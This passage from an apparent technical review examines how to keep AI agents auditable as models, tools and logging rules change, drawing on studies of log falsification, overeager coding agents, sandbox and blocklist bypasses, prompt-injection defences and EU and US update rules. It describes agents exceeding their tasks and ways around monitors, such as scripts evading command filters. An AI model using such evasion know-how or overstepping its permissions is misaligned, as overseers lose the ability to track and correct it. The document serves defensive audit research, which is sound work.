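Counting matters because otherwise one genuine event could justify several entries. Dai and colleagues gave a language model their comparison rules and asked it to add false statements that the comparison would miss, in two rounds of 50 attempts. Across both rounds, the original rules caught all 65 newly written statements but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine statement from the same log. After the first round, they wrote a stricter rule that let each ledger entry account for only one log entry. This rule caught all 50 attempts in the second round, even though they had told the model about the change. But it also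 raised false alarms on 2 of 21 clean logs from one coding agent.

Metere's comparison ignores order, time and content, so it would accept an email that went to the right address with the wrong attachment, or a payment the agent made before a person approved it. Metere also lists three cases outside its scope: an agent that leaks information only by reading, a change that the agent reverses before the comparison, and a privileged operator who helps the agent and whose own actions are correctly logged.

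Failing to record reads is a serious omission for a document agent. If the agent opens a confidential file it has no permission to see, no file changes and no email goes out, so an auditor can learn of this only from a record made when the agent opened the file or received its contents.

### Recording through two channels

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often coding agents do more than the user asked, such as deleting the only copy of a password file when asked to tidy a folder. They also counted reading certain sensitive files as overstepping, so they had to record reads as well as changes. Any action their recording missed would also be missing from their results.

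Qu and colleagues first placed a wrapper around common shell commands, such as those that delete files or download web pages. But the agents also had built-in tools that read, search and edit files without using the shell, so the researchers added a second channel, the stream of events each product reports about its own activity. They also took fingerprints of the files before and after each run. They recorded about 7,500 runs of four products this way.

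Some channels are more independent than others. The test environment takes the fingerprints, so they reveal a lasting change to a file whatever tool made it. They do not reveal reads, or a temporary file that the agent created and deleted during the run. When the agent reads a file with a built-in tool, the auditor has only the event stream, which the agent product writes. Qu and colleagues could reasonably rely on the event stream because they were studying products whose makers had no apparent reason to hide anything. But the coverage result implies that the event stream could not support an operator's claim that its agent never opened a forbidden file.

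Dai and colleagues' ledger would help with some of these reads. When a built-in tool reads a file, the harness normally sends the contents to the model, so they appear in the recorded messages. But if a script reads a file and uploads it without returning the contents to the model, the messages contain only the command that started the script. To detect the read, the operator would need a record from the operating system.

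### How common and how costly

None of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Only three keep a log to which the software can add entries but not change or remove them. A language model made these judgements and had to quote the source code for each. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and also found none with an independently checkable record.

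Nian and colleagues offer less direct evidence from an automated scan of the source code of six open-source agent projects, including SWE-agent. The scan produced 617 security findings and classed 269 of them as critical. Tools that accept input from the model without validating it accounted for 64 per cent of all findings. Nian and colleagues argue that a system with such flaws cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions, but they acknowledge that the findings measure security, not auditability. A tool might log nothing even if it is secure, or run a dangerous command and log it perfectly. A scan of source code also can't establish what record a particular run left.

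Recording at a checkpoint seems to add little delay. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a system that intercepts each tool call, checks it against a policy and writes a signed, hash-chained entry. In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than about 23 milliseconds for 99 per cent of calls. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the difference.

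Aegis reaches the highest of Nian and colleagues' four levels of integrity (no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed), but a log can reach any of these levels and still be missing an action. Coverage also depends on where actions are intercepted. Son points out that if a safety library runs inside the agent's own process, other code in that process can avoid calling it, replace its functions or change the result it returns. An operator who relies on such a library would also have to isolate the agent so that it could not act without the library, and the 8.3 milliseconds do not include any time that this isolation adds.

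## When the model or a tool changes but the written configuration does not

An agent can change even if its operator changes none of the written rules. The model's supplier may replace the model under the same name, and the maintainer of an outside tool may change what the tool does. The comparisons of permissions, logging rules and action sequences are all based on the written text, so they remain valid after such a change only if the text limits what any new model or tool could do.

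### Treating every permitted call as possible

Nobody can list in advance the calls that a particular language model will make, so analysts usually assume that it may make any call the rules permit, in any order. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) takes this approach. It ignores the model's internal state and considers only the calls the model can send to its tools, assuming that the surrounding software can intercept each one before it takes effect. Shivakumar and colleagues similarly require Agenra to stop a forbidden call even if the agent proposes it deliberately.

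The assumption has some basis in how language models write tool calls. A model writes a call in small pieces of text, and at each step it assigns some probability to every possible piece. Unless the operator's settings exclude unlikely pieces, the model could eventually produce any call that the tool accepts.

Under this assumption, R(C) depends on the tools, the permission policy and the harness, but not on the model. If a reviewer proves containment between two such sets, the result still holds when the model changes. In *The Same Zero*, Yin (2026) tested a practical version of this idea by placing two checks between a model and its tools. One check refused any high-risk call unless the platform itself had recorded a confirmation. The other restricted the call's arguments, for example to known recipients. Yin then planted malicious instructions in 30 scenarios, with 12 attack variants in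 each. DeepSeek-chat proposed a high-risk action in about half the cases and Llama 3.1 8B in about a third, but no attack succeeded with either model.

The assumption also means that the comparison can't be used to assess the effect of changing the model. If the operator replaces only the model, the two sets of permitted paths are identical, so gap containment holds automatically, even if the new model uses an unlogged payment tool far more often than the old one. The result is reassuring only if the March gap was empty or small.

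The assumption can also make a harmless update fail the comparison. Suppose the April mail tool gains an optional field for blind copies, and the log doesn't record it. The operator's instructions tell the agent never to use the field, and in testing it never does. The update still fails, because the rules permit a blind copy to a newspaper. The operator can easily satisfy the reviewer by logging the field or by making the gateway reject any call that fills it in.

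### A single call with open-ended effects

A shell runs any command the agent writes, and a code interpreter runs any program. Suppose the March and April policies both let the agent use a shell, so the two sets of permitted calls are equal. Between the two versions, the operator sets up the agent's machine with a program for managing the firm's cloud account and a stored password. The agent can now delete the firm's databases, although no permission rule has changed.

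Rules about the text of a command do little to limit its effects. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an extension that compares each command with a list of forbidden patterns. Its demonstration version blocks two standard commands for deleting files and folders. A short Python script can delete the same files without either command, and the paper acknowledges that a determined agent can get around the extension.

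A reviewer can instead compare what the operating system lets the shell reach. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a system that runs each command in a sandbox containing only the files the agent may use. The sandbox has no direct connection to the internet, so outside traffic has to pass through a proxy, which blocks forbidden destinations. Any programs the command starts inherit the same limits. The reviewer can then compare finite lists of files and destinations, and assume that a command may do anything within those limits.

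This repair makes the analysis less precise. If the sandbox exposes a folder of contracts and allows connections to a file-sharing site, the reviewer has to assume that any command might upload any contract. The proxy can record which contract left only if it can read encrypted traffic.

The sandbox may also cover less than the operator expects. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, explains that the operating system confines shell commands and the programs they start. But local MCP servers and hooks run with the user's full access, and built-in file and web tools follow permission rules instead. The agent can also retry a command outside the sandbox without asking the user if an existing rule allows that command. So a reviewer has to examine these exceptions as well as the sandbox settings.

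### Tools that change behind the same name

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the public registry of MCP servers, which listed 21,643 servers in August 2026. Of the 8,900 that had published more than one version, about 41 per cent had changed a description, destination or similar detail while keeping the same identifiers. Among them, 370 had moved to a different host under the same registered name. Kraishan expects most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. The registry also stores no tool definitions, so it cannot show whether a tool's inputs have changed.

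Other figures suggest that descriptions change less often. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tracked the registry for 89 days. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that descriptions changed at only 8.6 per cent of 19,099 servers in that time. Part of the difference comes from the denominator. Kraishan found rewritten descriptions at 3,242 servers over a period of up to eleven months, which is 36 per cent of the servers with several versions but only 15 per cent of the whole registry.

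Many remote servers stop working. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) reports that the share of valid remote servers fell from 73 to 52 per cent in twelve weeks. Losing a tool may break a workflow, but it does not enlarge the audit gap if the remaining paths leave the same records.

Operators often *pin* a tool, which means fixing the version they install, but the tool's behaviour can still change. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 servers eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses while their version numbers stayed the same. Three were weather tools with new content. Three others changed the form of their error messages after a reinstallation because they relied on a component whose version was not pinned. The responses of the seventh, which recommends AWS documentation, gradually became entirely different. Chen and colleagues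 found no evidence of malice in any of the changes.

A change in a tool's effects usually matters more to an audit than a change in its responses. If a note-taking tool starts forwarding every note to an outsider, the same permitted call has an effect that the March analysis did not include. A new weather report adds no action path, because the reviewer already assumes that the model may make any permitted call, whatever a tool returns. An exception is a response that determines what the agent may do next, such as a directory entry that supplies the only permitted email address.

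Checking that a tool's definition has not changed takes little effort, but it misses changes in behaviour. ProbeID also checks behaviour. When the operator approves a tool, the software stores the tool's responses to up to 512 test inputs. Later, it sends a secret random selection of those inputs and compares the new responses with the stored ones. If a change affects a fraction φ of inputs, the chance that *m* independent probes all miss it is (1 − φ)ᵐ. If a change affects one input in twenty, 59 probes will all miss it about 5 per cent of the time.

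In tests on eight altered tools, an exact comparison of responses accepted the altered version 15 per cent of the time with 8 probes, and never with 64. Two other altered tools passed every time because no stored input triggered the change. A full check can take 512 calls and several minutes on a slow remote tool, and a legitimate update requires a new set of stored responses. Probing also runs the tool, so Chen and colleagues limit it to read-only or sandboxed calls, which rules out probing a live payment tool. Probing would also not reveal the forwarded notes if the tool still returned its usual response.

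To prevent the forwarding, the operator could run a fixed copy of the tool in its own sandbox and block outside connections. The operator would then have to maintain the copy, and could not copy a service that exists only on its supplier's machines. For such services, Kraishan recommends that clients remember the approved host and alert the user if it changes. Bharti recommends tying approval to the exact content. Bharti also recommends periodically checking every server, because rechecking mainly those that have changed before misses too many changes in the others.

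### Effects that a tool does not declare

A tool can also do more than it declares from the start, as Agenra's batch tool did when it deleted something without declaring the deletion. The proof about permitted calls was correct, but the tool's description was wrong. An operator can guard against this by giving each tool a separate credential that doesn't allow deletion. The outside service then refuses any deletion the tool attempts. This works only if the service offers such narrow credentials, and the operator has to manage one for every tool.

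A rule can also miss arguments that a tool does declare. Yin's second check looked for fields with names such as "recipient" and "to". The email tool in AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, names its fields "recipients", "cc" and "bcc". The check therefore never examined an email's recipients and gave no warning. It also let three malicious password changes through in the banking tasks, because a password change has no recipient to check.

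Adding the missing names made the check block legitimate calls. In AgentDojo's travel tasks, 28 of the 29 calls blocked by the extended check were legitimate emails to the user's wife, and it still missed an attack that used calendar events. A stricter variant, which blocked any high-risk call if it recognised no target, also stopped that attack. An operator who adopts this default has to describe every new tool properly before the agent can use it for high-risk actions.

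### Rules that depend on meaning

If a firm's policy is "disclose nothing identifying", an email that mentions "the partner who left the Leeds office in May" breaks it without naming anybody. Comparing the recipient, size and attachment fingerprint cannot determine whether the email complied, because none of those fields shows the violation.

Zhao and colleagues require four things for an auditable claim: a versioned policy, the actions and period the claim covers, records from named writers, and a decision rule. A policy about identifying information can meet the first three requirements but lack a decision rule.

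One of Yin's test cases, an AgentDojo task, shows why structured rules work poorly here. The user's new landlord has the same account number that the attacker uses in other tasks. If the list of approved payees includes that number, the rules allow the attacker's payments, and if it doesn't, the agent can't pay the rent. The two calls can be identical, and only the surrounding instructions show which is legitimate.

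The operator could replace the policy with a narrower rule, such as "send only documents marked public". A program can check this rule, but it blocks some harmless documents and depends on correct markings. Using a language model to write the formal rule adds another source of error. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one benchmark, only 25 to 34 per cent of machine translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. The paper rates the evidence for most of its survey's main findings as very uncertain, so the exact figures may not apply to audit rules.

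Another option is to store the full text of every message and let a person or a separate model judge it later. The reviewer can then compare two configurations without knowing how the judge will decide. If the update adds no behaviour and the old record can be computed from the new one, coverage preservation holds for every policy about the agent's actions, including those no program can evaluate. Storing the text protects the evidence but does not make the judgement reliable, so the firm should keep the judge fixed while it compares the two versions. It also has to store a large amount of sensitive text.

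### Records that the model writes itself

Some auditors read the model's written reasoning to find out why it acted, especially when a policy concerns purpose, because the actions alone may fit several purposes. The assumption that the model may make any permitted call does not help these auditors, because it covers what the agent does, not what the model writes about it. Under identical logging rules, one model may explain that it opened a medical file to prepare for surgery, while its successor opens the same file without explanation.

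A new model may also solve hard problems without writing out any reasoning. Updating to such a model could therefore widen the gap for any policy whose verdicts depend on written reasoning, even if the log keeps all its fields.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose monitoring written reasoning for changes. Their method converts each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages these lists over at least 500 approved runs of a high-risk agent, and measures how far the average of recent runs has moved. They describe the written reasoning as only a proxy, because it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A shift in the average also does not show whether the text has become less useful to an auditor, since a new model may express the same reasons in different words.

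A more reliable fix is to base verdicts on records from outside the model and use the model's reasoning only as a lead for investigators. For a rule about why the agent may open a patient's file, the firm could require the agent to select the patient's appointment first and have the appointment system log the selection. But the agent would then lose access in legitimate cases that the firm did not anticipate.

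### What replayed runs can establish

A reviewer can also run the old and new versions on the same tasks and look for differences. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a form of this for conversations. The method takes recent conversations with the current model, has the candidate model write the next reply, and uses an automated audit to estimate how often the candidate misbehaves. After release, running the same audit on real traffic shows whether the estimates were right. Because the method tests one reply at a time, it may not reproduce the state of the tools or how a conversation develops over several turns.

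Replay is harder for agents that use tools. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, gives the example of an agent that used to fetch a submission and then the policy on submissions. The new version fetches the policy first. If the test software returns the recorded responses in their original order, the agent receives the wrong document and fails for a reason unrelated to its behaviour. Song therefore uses simulated tools that choose a response based on the call's arguments and the current state. Even so, recordings stop being valid once the agent takes an unrecorded path, which may be the path the reviewer needs to see.

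A single replayed run can disprove containment. If the new version sends a payment that its log omits, the reviewer has a candidate counterexample to check against the approved version. A run can also expose a mistake in a proof's assumptions, such as when a tool deletes a file that its declaration does not mention. But clean runs cannot prove that no counterexample exists, because the next run may take a different path.

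Clean runs limit how common failures are likely to be. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

After 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 failures a day for an agent that runs a million times a day. Lowering that upper bound to one failure a day would take about three million clean runs. Small test sets provide much weaker evidence. Song requires an agent to pass all of three to five trials of each safety case, but an agent that breaks a rule in one run out of ten would still pass all five trials of a case 59 per cent of the time.

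The bound also requires that the test runs resemble real use. Replaying 300 recorded tasks ten times gives 3,000 runs but covers only 300 tasks. An attacker looks for inputs that make the agent fail, so even a very low failure rate on ordinary tasks offers little protection.

### Equal scores with different guarantees

Yin compared the two structural checks with a more common defence that combined a warning in the model's instructions with a filter for suspicious words. Both defences stopped every attack in Yin's own tests.

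| Result | Confirmation and argument checks | Warning and word filter |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks in Yin's tests | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks in which DeepSeek-chat proposed a high-risk action | 50% | 23% |
| Legitimate actions completed | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Successful attacks in AgentDojo's banking tasks | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Successful attacks in a set of 16 poisoned tool descriptions | 0 | 1 |

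The structural checks worked even when the model followed the attacker's instructions. The warning worked because DeepSeek-chat proposed the attacker's action but left out the details needed to carry it out. It also left out the details for legitimate requests, so it completed none of them. Under the same warning, Llama 3.1 8B proposed an action in only 1 per cent of attacks, which suggests that the effect depends heavily on the model. An operator who relied on DeepSeek-chat's omissions would have no reason to expect the same protection from a replacement model.

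On the banking tasks, the structural checks let through 3 attacks in 576 runs, compared with 11 for the other defence, but the difference could be due to chance. In AgentDojo's other three sets of tasks, the checks did not measurably improve on having no defence, partly because the legitimate recipients did not form a fixed list. A third defence, which limited the tools available for each task, let through no attacks in the 576 banking runs. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.5 per cent on its failure rate, and Yin's slightly more cautious formula gives 0.7 per cent. However, this defence completed only a quarter of the user's tasks.

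Task success is an equally poor guide. When Chen and colleagues replaced some of an agent's tools with altered copies, the agent received at least one wrong value in 15 of 16 tasks, but the benchmark still scored every task as successful.

### Treating every model change as a new release

Several proposals require retesting whenever the model changes. Narayanan and Nagaraj, who write about financial institutions, would suspend the agent at once, discard the stored baseline of its reasoning, and reinstate it only after it passes validation again. They allow no exceptions for agents in the top two of their three risk tiers. Song treats a forced move to another model as "a release in its own right". The operator records the new model with the exact prompts, tools and policies that will run with it, then verifies the whole set again.

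*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar recommendation for agents that help industrial plants recover from faults. The operator pins the model, logs its identifier with every decision, and replays a set of recorded faults after each update. A separate program checks whether each proposed recovery is acceptable. This check is better than comparing the new model's text with the old model's, because two differently worded plans can both be safe.

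None of these papers tests its rule on an actual change of model. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 agents using artificial data and no language model. They made one agent fail and checked that the system blocked the six agents that depended on it, but did not test a new model version. One of Song's two case studies uses ordinary software without a model, and the other uses invented numbers. Vyas and colleagues report no performance figures.

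The proposals also depend on the operator noticing the change. Narayanan and Nagaraj detect new versions by regularly querying the supplier's service, and Vyas and colleagues warn that cloud models may change without notice. If the supplier keeps the same identifier, neither the query nor the log reveals the replacement. Chen and colleagues mention Model Equality Testing, a statistical method that checks whether a service's outputs still match those of a trusted model. An operator could run such a test on a schedule, but because it relies on samples, it could miss a change that affects only rare inputs.

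## Deciding whether an update needs a new review

Comparing permissions, action sequences and records can produce a proof, a counterexample or no answer. A laboratory or regulator then has to decide whether its earlier approval still stands. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) argues that approving an agent cannot be a one-time decision and that deployers need clear criteria for release, update and withdrawal. No regulator appears to base such criteria on audit coverage, so the procedure below combines the methods described so far. It covers only whether an earlier review of auditability still holds. A reviewer has to judge separately whether a new tool is safe or lawful.

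### A procedure for one update

1. The reviewer writes down the approved configuration, the policies that matter and the types of action they cover. The reviewer also decides when an auditor will read the records, because a log that the operator deletes after three months cannot support an audit after six.
2. The operator submits the approved and updated configurations, a list that matches renamed tools, and any facts the rules depend on, such as the members of each approved group.
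3. The reviewer compares the permissions call by call, and compares whole sequences if any rule depends on earlier calls. This produces a description of every path that the update adds.
4. The reviewer compares the logging rules and the records they produce. If the update adds no paths and a program can compute the old record from the new one, gap containment follows. Otherwise the reviewer tests gap containment separately for each policy.
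5. The reviewer lists the routes by which the agent can act, checks who writes the record for each, and sends a harmless test action down each one.
6. The reviewer makes one of three decisions.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The comparisons prove gap containment for every policy, and every test action appears in the expected record | Keep the earlier approval |
| The comparisons return counterexamples, and the reviewer can describe all of them | Review only those paths |
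| A checker returns "unknown", nobody can reconstruct the approved configuration, or the operators now write a record that an independent component used to write | Review the whole configuration |

Suppose the firm's document agent has only one policy, which restricts who receives its messages. In April the operator replaces the model, stops logging the size of each email and adds a calendar tool that sends unlogged invitations. An auditor can still check the policy after the first two changes, but not after the third, because the log no longer shows everyone the agent contacts.

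The operator responds by routing all calendar calls through a gateway that logs the invited address. The reviewer then reruns the whole record comparison, including the email paths, because an added path can make an old one unauditable. If the comparison now passes, the March approval still applies, and nobody has to review the email rules again.

Sometimes the operator cannot close a gap, and the reviewer decides to tolerate it. The reviewer can record this by keeping a *permitted gap*, G, which starts as Gap(C). If the reviewer accepts a set A of new unauditable paths, G becomes G ∪ A (all the paths in either set), and the gap of every later version must lie within G. When an update makes some paths in G auditable, the reviewer can remove them from G. Otherwise an operator who repaired a log in April could undo the repair in May and still pass, because G would still include the paths that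 were unauditable in March.

### What the reviewer can check alone

| Subject | What the operator submits | What the reviewer can recheck | What the reviewer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Both policies, tool definitions and group lists | The solver's result, using a separate copy of the solver | The gateway enforces the submitted policy |
| Sequences | A state machine for each version, or a certificate | The certificate or the inclusion test | The harness follows the state machine |
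| Records | Log formats, logging rules and sample entries | The search for two paths with the same record | Each writer records what its rules require |
| Routes | A list of routes, with network and sandbox settings | Test actions, matched against independent records | The list is complete |
| Version in use | Fingerprints of the configuration files | The fingerprints of the files on the running system | The supplier has not replaced a hosted model or tool |

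Some results are much easier to check than to find. A counterexample is one path, or a pair of paths, that the reviewer can try. To show containment, an operator can often supply the matching between two logging rules or the pairs of states in a simulation, and the reviewer only has to confirm each item. A regulator with few staff can therefore leave much of the searching to the operator, but if no short certificate exists, the reviewer has to repeat the search.

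Operators may also have an incentive to get a broad first version approved. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, notes that providers can choose how broadly to scope a first assessment, which affects how much reassessment later changes require. Under gap containment, the same incentive favours a large initial gap, because later versions can use any path in it without limit. The reviewer should therefore require the operator to justify or close each type of path in the first gap.

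### How existing rules treat updates

Existing rules compare other properties of the two versions. The table covers two tests in the EU's AI Act, one in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and one in US law on medical devices.

| Rule | What is compared | Baseline | Role of audit coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, "substantial modification" | Compliance with the Act, and intended purpose | The system as first assessed, including changes planned at that time | Indirect, through the logging duty |
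| AI Act, systems already in use | The system's design | The design when the high-risk rules start to apply | None stated |
| Code of Practice, "similarly safe or safer" models | Risk scenarios, benchmark scores and known characteristics | A reference model that meets the Code's conditions | Relevant only if losing it would materially raise a systemic risk |
| US change control plans for medical devices | The change, and the plan that describes it | The authorised device and its plan | None stated |

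### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to check them against its requirements in a *conformity assessment*. Under Article 43, a system that has already been assessed needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Recital 128 describes this as a change that may affect compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, or a change in the system's intended purpose.

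Article 43 exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release if the provider determined those changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. Adding a calendar tool to an agent is not learning, so this wording does not obviously cover it. CERRE treats changes anticipated in the first assessment as a separate ground for exemption, which might cover a planned tool.

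Audit coverage matters here because Article 12 requires logging. An update that switched off logging would affect compliance, but one that removed only the recipient's address from the logs might not, because the article does not specify which records an auditor needs to check a claim.

Many ordinary updates are hard to classify. In one of CERRE's hypothetical cases, a retailer uses a high-risk system to screen job applicants, and the vendor replaces the underlying model, which significantly changes the system's accuracy. In another, the retailer uses the vendor's settings page to lower the score needed for the shortlist. This may change the risk even though the code and training data stay the same. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on such questions in June 2026.

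General-purpose assistants usually have no conformity assessment to serve as a baseline. If a provider adds tools and planning to such an assistant, the agent may start contributing to a high-risk task, such as choosing between job applicants, even though nobody deployed it for that purpose. CERRE concludes that the test for substantial modification does not carry over directly to these systems. To use gap containment, a reviewer would have to approve a first version before comparing updates with it.

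The high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the Act, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU product law, such as medical devices.

The amending regulation contains a second test for updates. High-risk systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date come under these rules only if their designs later undergo "significant changes". Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private firm could therefore put a high-risk agent into service in November 2027 and have no logging duty under Article 12 until it changed the design significantly. It is unclear from the phrase or its context whether removing a log field would count as a significant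 change.

### The EU Code of Practice

The Code of Practice helps developers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code is voluntary, dates from 10 July 2025, and has been signed by companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its safety chapter covers models that pose *systemic risks*, meaning risks of large-scale harm from, for example, biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI.

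Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, set out when a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk:

- The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the risk could arise.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
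- The developer knows of no other difference, for example in the model's tools or safety measures, that could be expected to raise the risk materially.

The reference model must either have passed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published. The developer must also know enough about the model and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

A new tool can matter under these conditions because the Code lists access to tools as a characteristic to compare. A missing log field matters only if it could materially raise a systemic risk. An agent that pays the wrong supplier without leaving a record would normally fall outside the test. The Code's reporting rules come closer to addressing auditability. Developers must report changes that affect how well safety measures work, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read.

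A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its earlier safety case must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) describes an imaginary developer that runs light, possibly automated tests before giving a model new tools, and repeats the full assessment after material changes to the model's capabilities, configurations or tools. METR does not present the draft as its own recommendation. The two levels of testing resemble the choice between reviewing counterexamples and reviewing everything, but the light tests estimate risk from samples of behaviour and do not identify which actions have lost their records.

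### US change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with a medical device. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the manufacturer then doesn't need a new application for changes consistent with the plan. FDA guidance recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks.

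Section 515C addresses whether devices remain safe and effective and does not require audit coverage. A manufacturer whose device included an agent could still write gap containment into its plan as a test that every update must pass before release.

A plan for updating one system may not cover the update's effects on another. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where system A estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and system C uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm after surgery. A's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance. The update makes A more accurate for elderly patients and probably does not count as a substantial modification under the EU Act. But C now receives risk estimates unlike those used to validate it, and may perform worse.

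Audit gaps can spread in the same way. Suppose the document agent's auditor relies on an authorization server to show who approved each email, and another team shortens that server's log. The agent's own configuration has not changed, but its emails may no longer be auditable. The reviewer should treat every system that supplies a necessary record as part of the configuration, even if a different team runs it.

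### How small tolerances add up

A similarity test with a tolerance can let small losses add up over many updates. Suppose a reviewer accepts any update that increases the number of possible unrecorded actions by at most 1 per cent over the previous version. After twenty updates that each add the full 1 per cent, an agent that started with 10,000 possible unrecorded actions has about 12,200 (10,000 × 1.01²⁰), an increase of 22 per cent, although every update passed. With one update a week, the increase after a year would be about 68 per cent.

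Comparing every version with the first one would limit the total increase to 1 per cent, but the number of unrecorded actions can stay the same while the actions themselves change. Suppose the first version of an agent has 100 unrecorded actions, and each update starts recording one of them and stops recording an action that the first version recorded. After 100 updates, the agent still has 100 unrecorded actions, but none of them is among the original 100.

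Gap containment would reject the first of these updates, because the action that lost its record was not in the approved gap. Since the relation is transitive, the gap stays within the original one no matter how many updates pass the check. The permitted gap can still grow if reviewers keep accepting exceptions, but each addition is then a recorded decision about named actions.

The Code of Practice could allow drift of the first kind. Samwald and colleagues let developers disregard minor increases in capability, and their conditions for reference models do not expressly rule out a model that itself qualified through its similarity to another model. If a developer used each model as the reference for the next, the disregarded increases could add up. The Code offers some protection because a reference model loses its status if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.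 The developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete the assessments it skipped.

US device law deals with a related problem more directly. Many manufacturers obtain clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a predetermined plan, section 515C allows comparison only with the version the FDA authorised before those changes.

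### Updates that add behaviour

Operators usually update an agent so that it can do something new, and any such update fails a strict test of "no new behaviour". Progent's low rate of expansions within a task therefore does not indicate how often product releases would fail it.

Gap containment allows additions that leave adequate records, such as the calendar tool once a gateway logs its invitations. The operator has to build the record at the same time as the tool, which is usually easier than adding it later. A tool with open-ended effects, such as a shell, is harder to accommodate. The operator may have to confine it to a sandbox, or the reviewer may have to add some of its effects to the permitted gap.

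A strict rule could also discourage useful repairs. Suppose an urgent security fix replaces a compromised mail service with one that keeps poorer logs. Refusing the update would protect the audit trail but leave the agent exposed to attack. The reviewer could instead accept the affected emails as a temporary exception and set a date on which the permitted gap shrinks again.

### Trade secrets and mistaken descriptions

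Operators may not want to disclose a configuration that competitors could copy, but the comparisons require only part of it. The reviewer needs the tool definitions, the permission and logging rules, and the parts of the harness that enforce those rules. The reviewer does not need the model's weights or training data, because the comparisons treat every permitted call as possible.

A regulator can also see material that the public cannot. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act, can order access to certain AI systems and explanations of them. The systems covered include many whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office can appoint independent experts and auditors, and the rules on access to its case files protect business secrets. Signatories to the Code of Practice already give the AI Office their full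 model reports, except for national security redactions, and can remove sensitive commercial information from any summary they publish.

A customer has no such powers, but could ask the operator to run the comparison on hardware that can prove which program it executed. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes using such hardware to produce audit evidence. The hardware could report the fingerprints of both configurations and whether containment held, without revealing either file. The customer would still need evidence that the operator is running the configuration with the second fingerprint.

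The operator's description may also be wrong. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend checking an agent's inventory against the identity provider, the store of passwords and keys, and the gateway's settings. They also want the auditor to examine the running agent's configuration, because a component with the right name and version may have loaded only some of its rules.

An exported file can be genuine but incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification service that recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses. For 74 of them, the recorded content ended exactly at the service's size limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A fingerprint of such a file is correct but covers only the part the service read. They therefore want each important record to show whether the reading finished, what it was meant to cover and what it left out.

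The reviewer can also check the operator's state machine for March against the sessions logged that month. If the state machine cannot produce one of those sessions, it is wrong. This check does not detect a state machine that overstates what the March version could do, so the reviewer also needs evidence that each listed tool was installed and usable at the time.

### Privacy

A complete record of an agent's actions may contain private messages, medical details and passwords. Bengio and colleagues warn that logs can become targets for attackers because they hold sensitive inputs and tool arguments, and that operators must secure the logs separately. An operator who logs more in response to every counterexample could create a serious privacy risk.

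Gap containment only requires the operator to log enough information to apply the stated policies, so the operator can drop any field that no policy uses. Zhao and colleagues recommend that an independent writer keep only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. An operator can also restrict the agent instead of recording more about it, for example by limiting the mail tool to the firm's lawyers.

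A log trimmed to fit today's policies may lack the records needed to answer a question that arises next year. A firm has to decide how much personal data to store in case such questions arise. It should also treat a shorter retention period as a change to the logging rules, since an action may become unauditable once its record is deleted.

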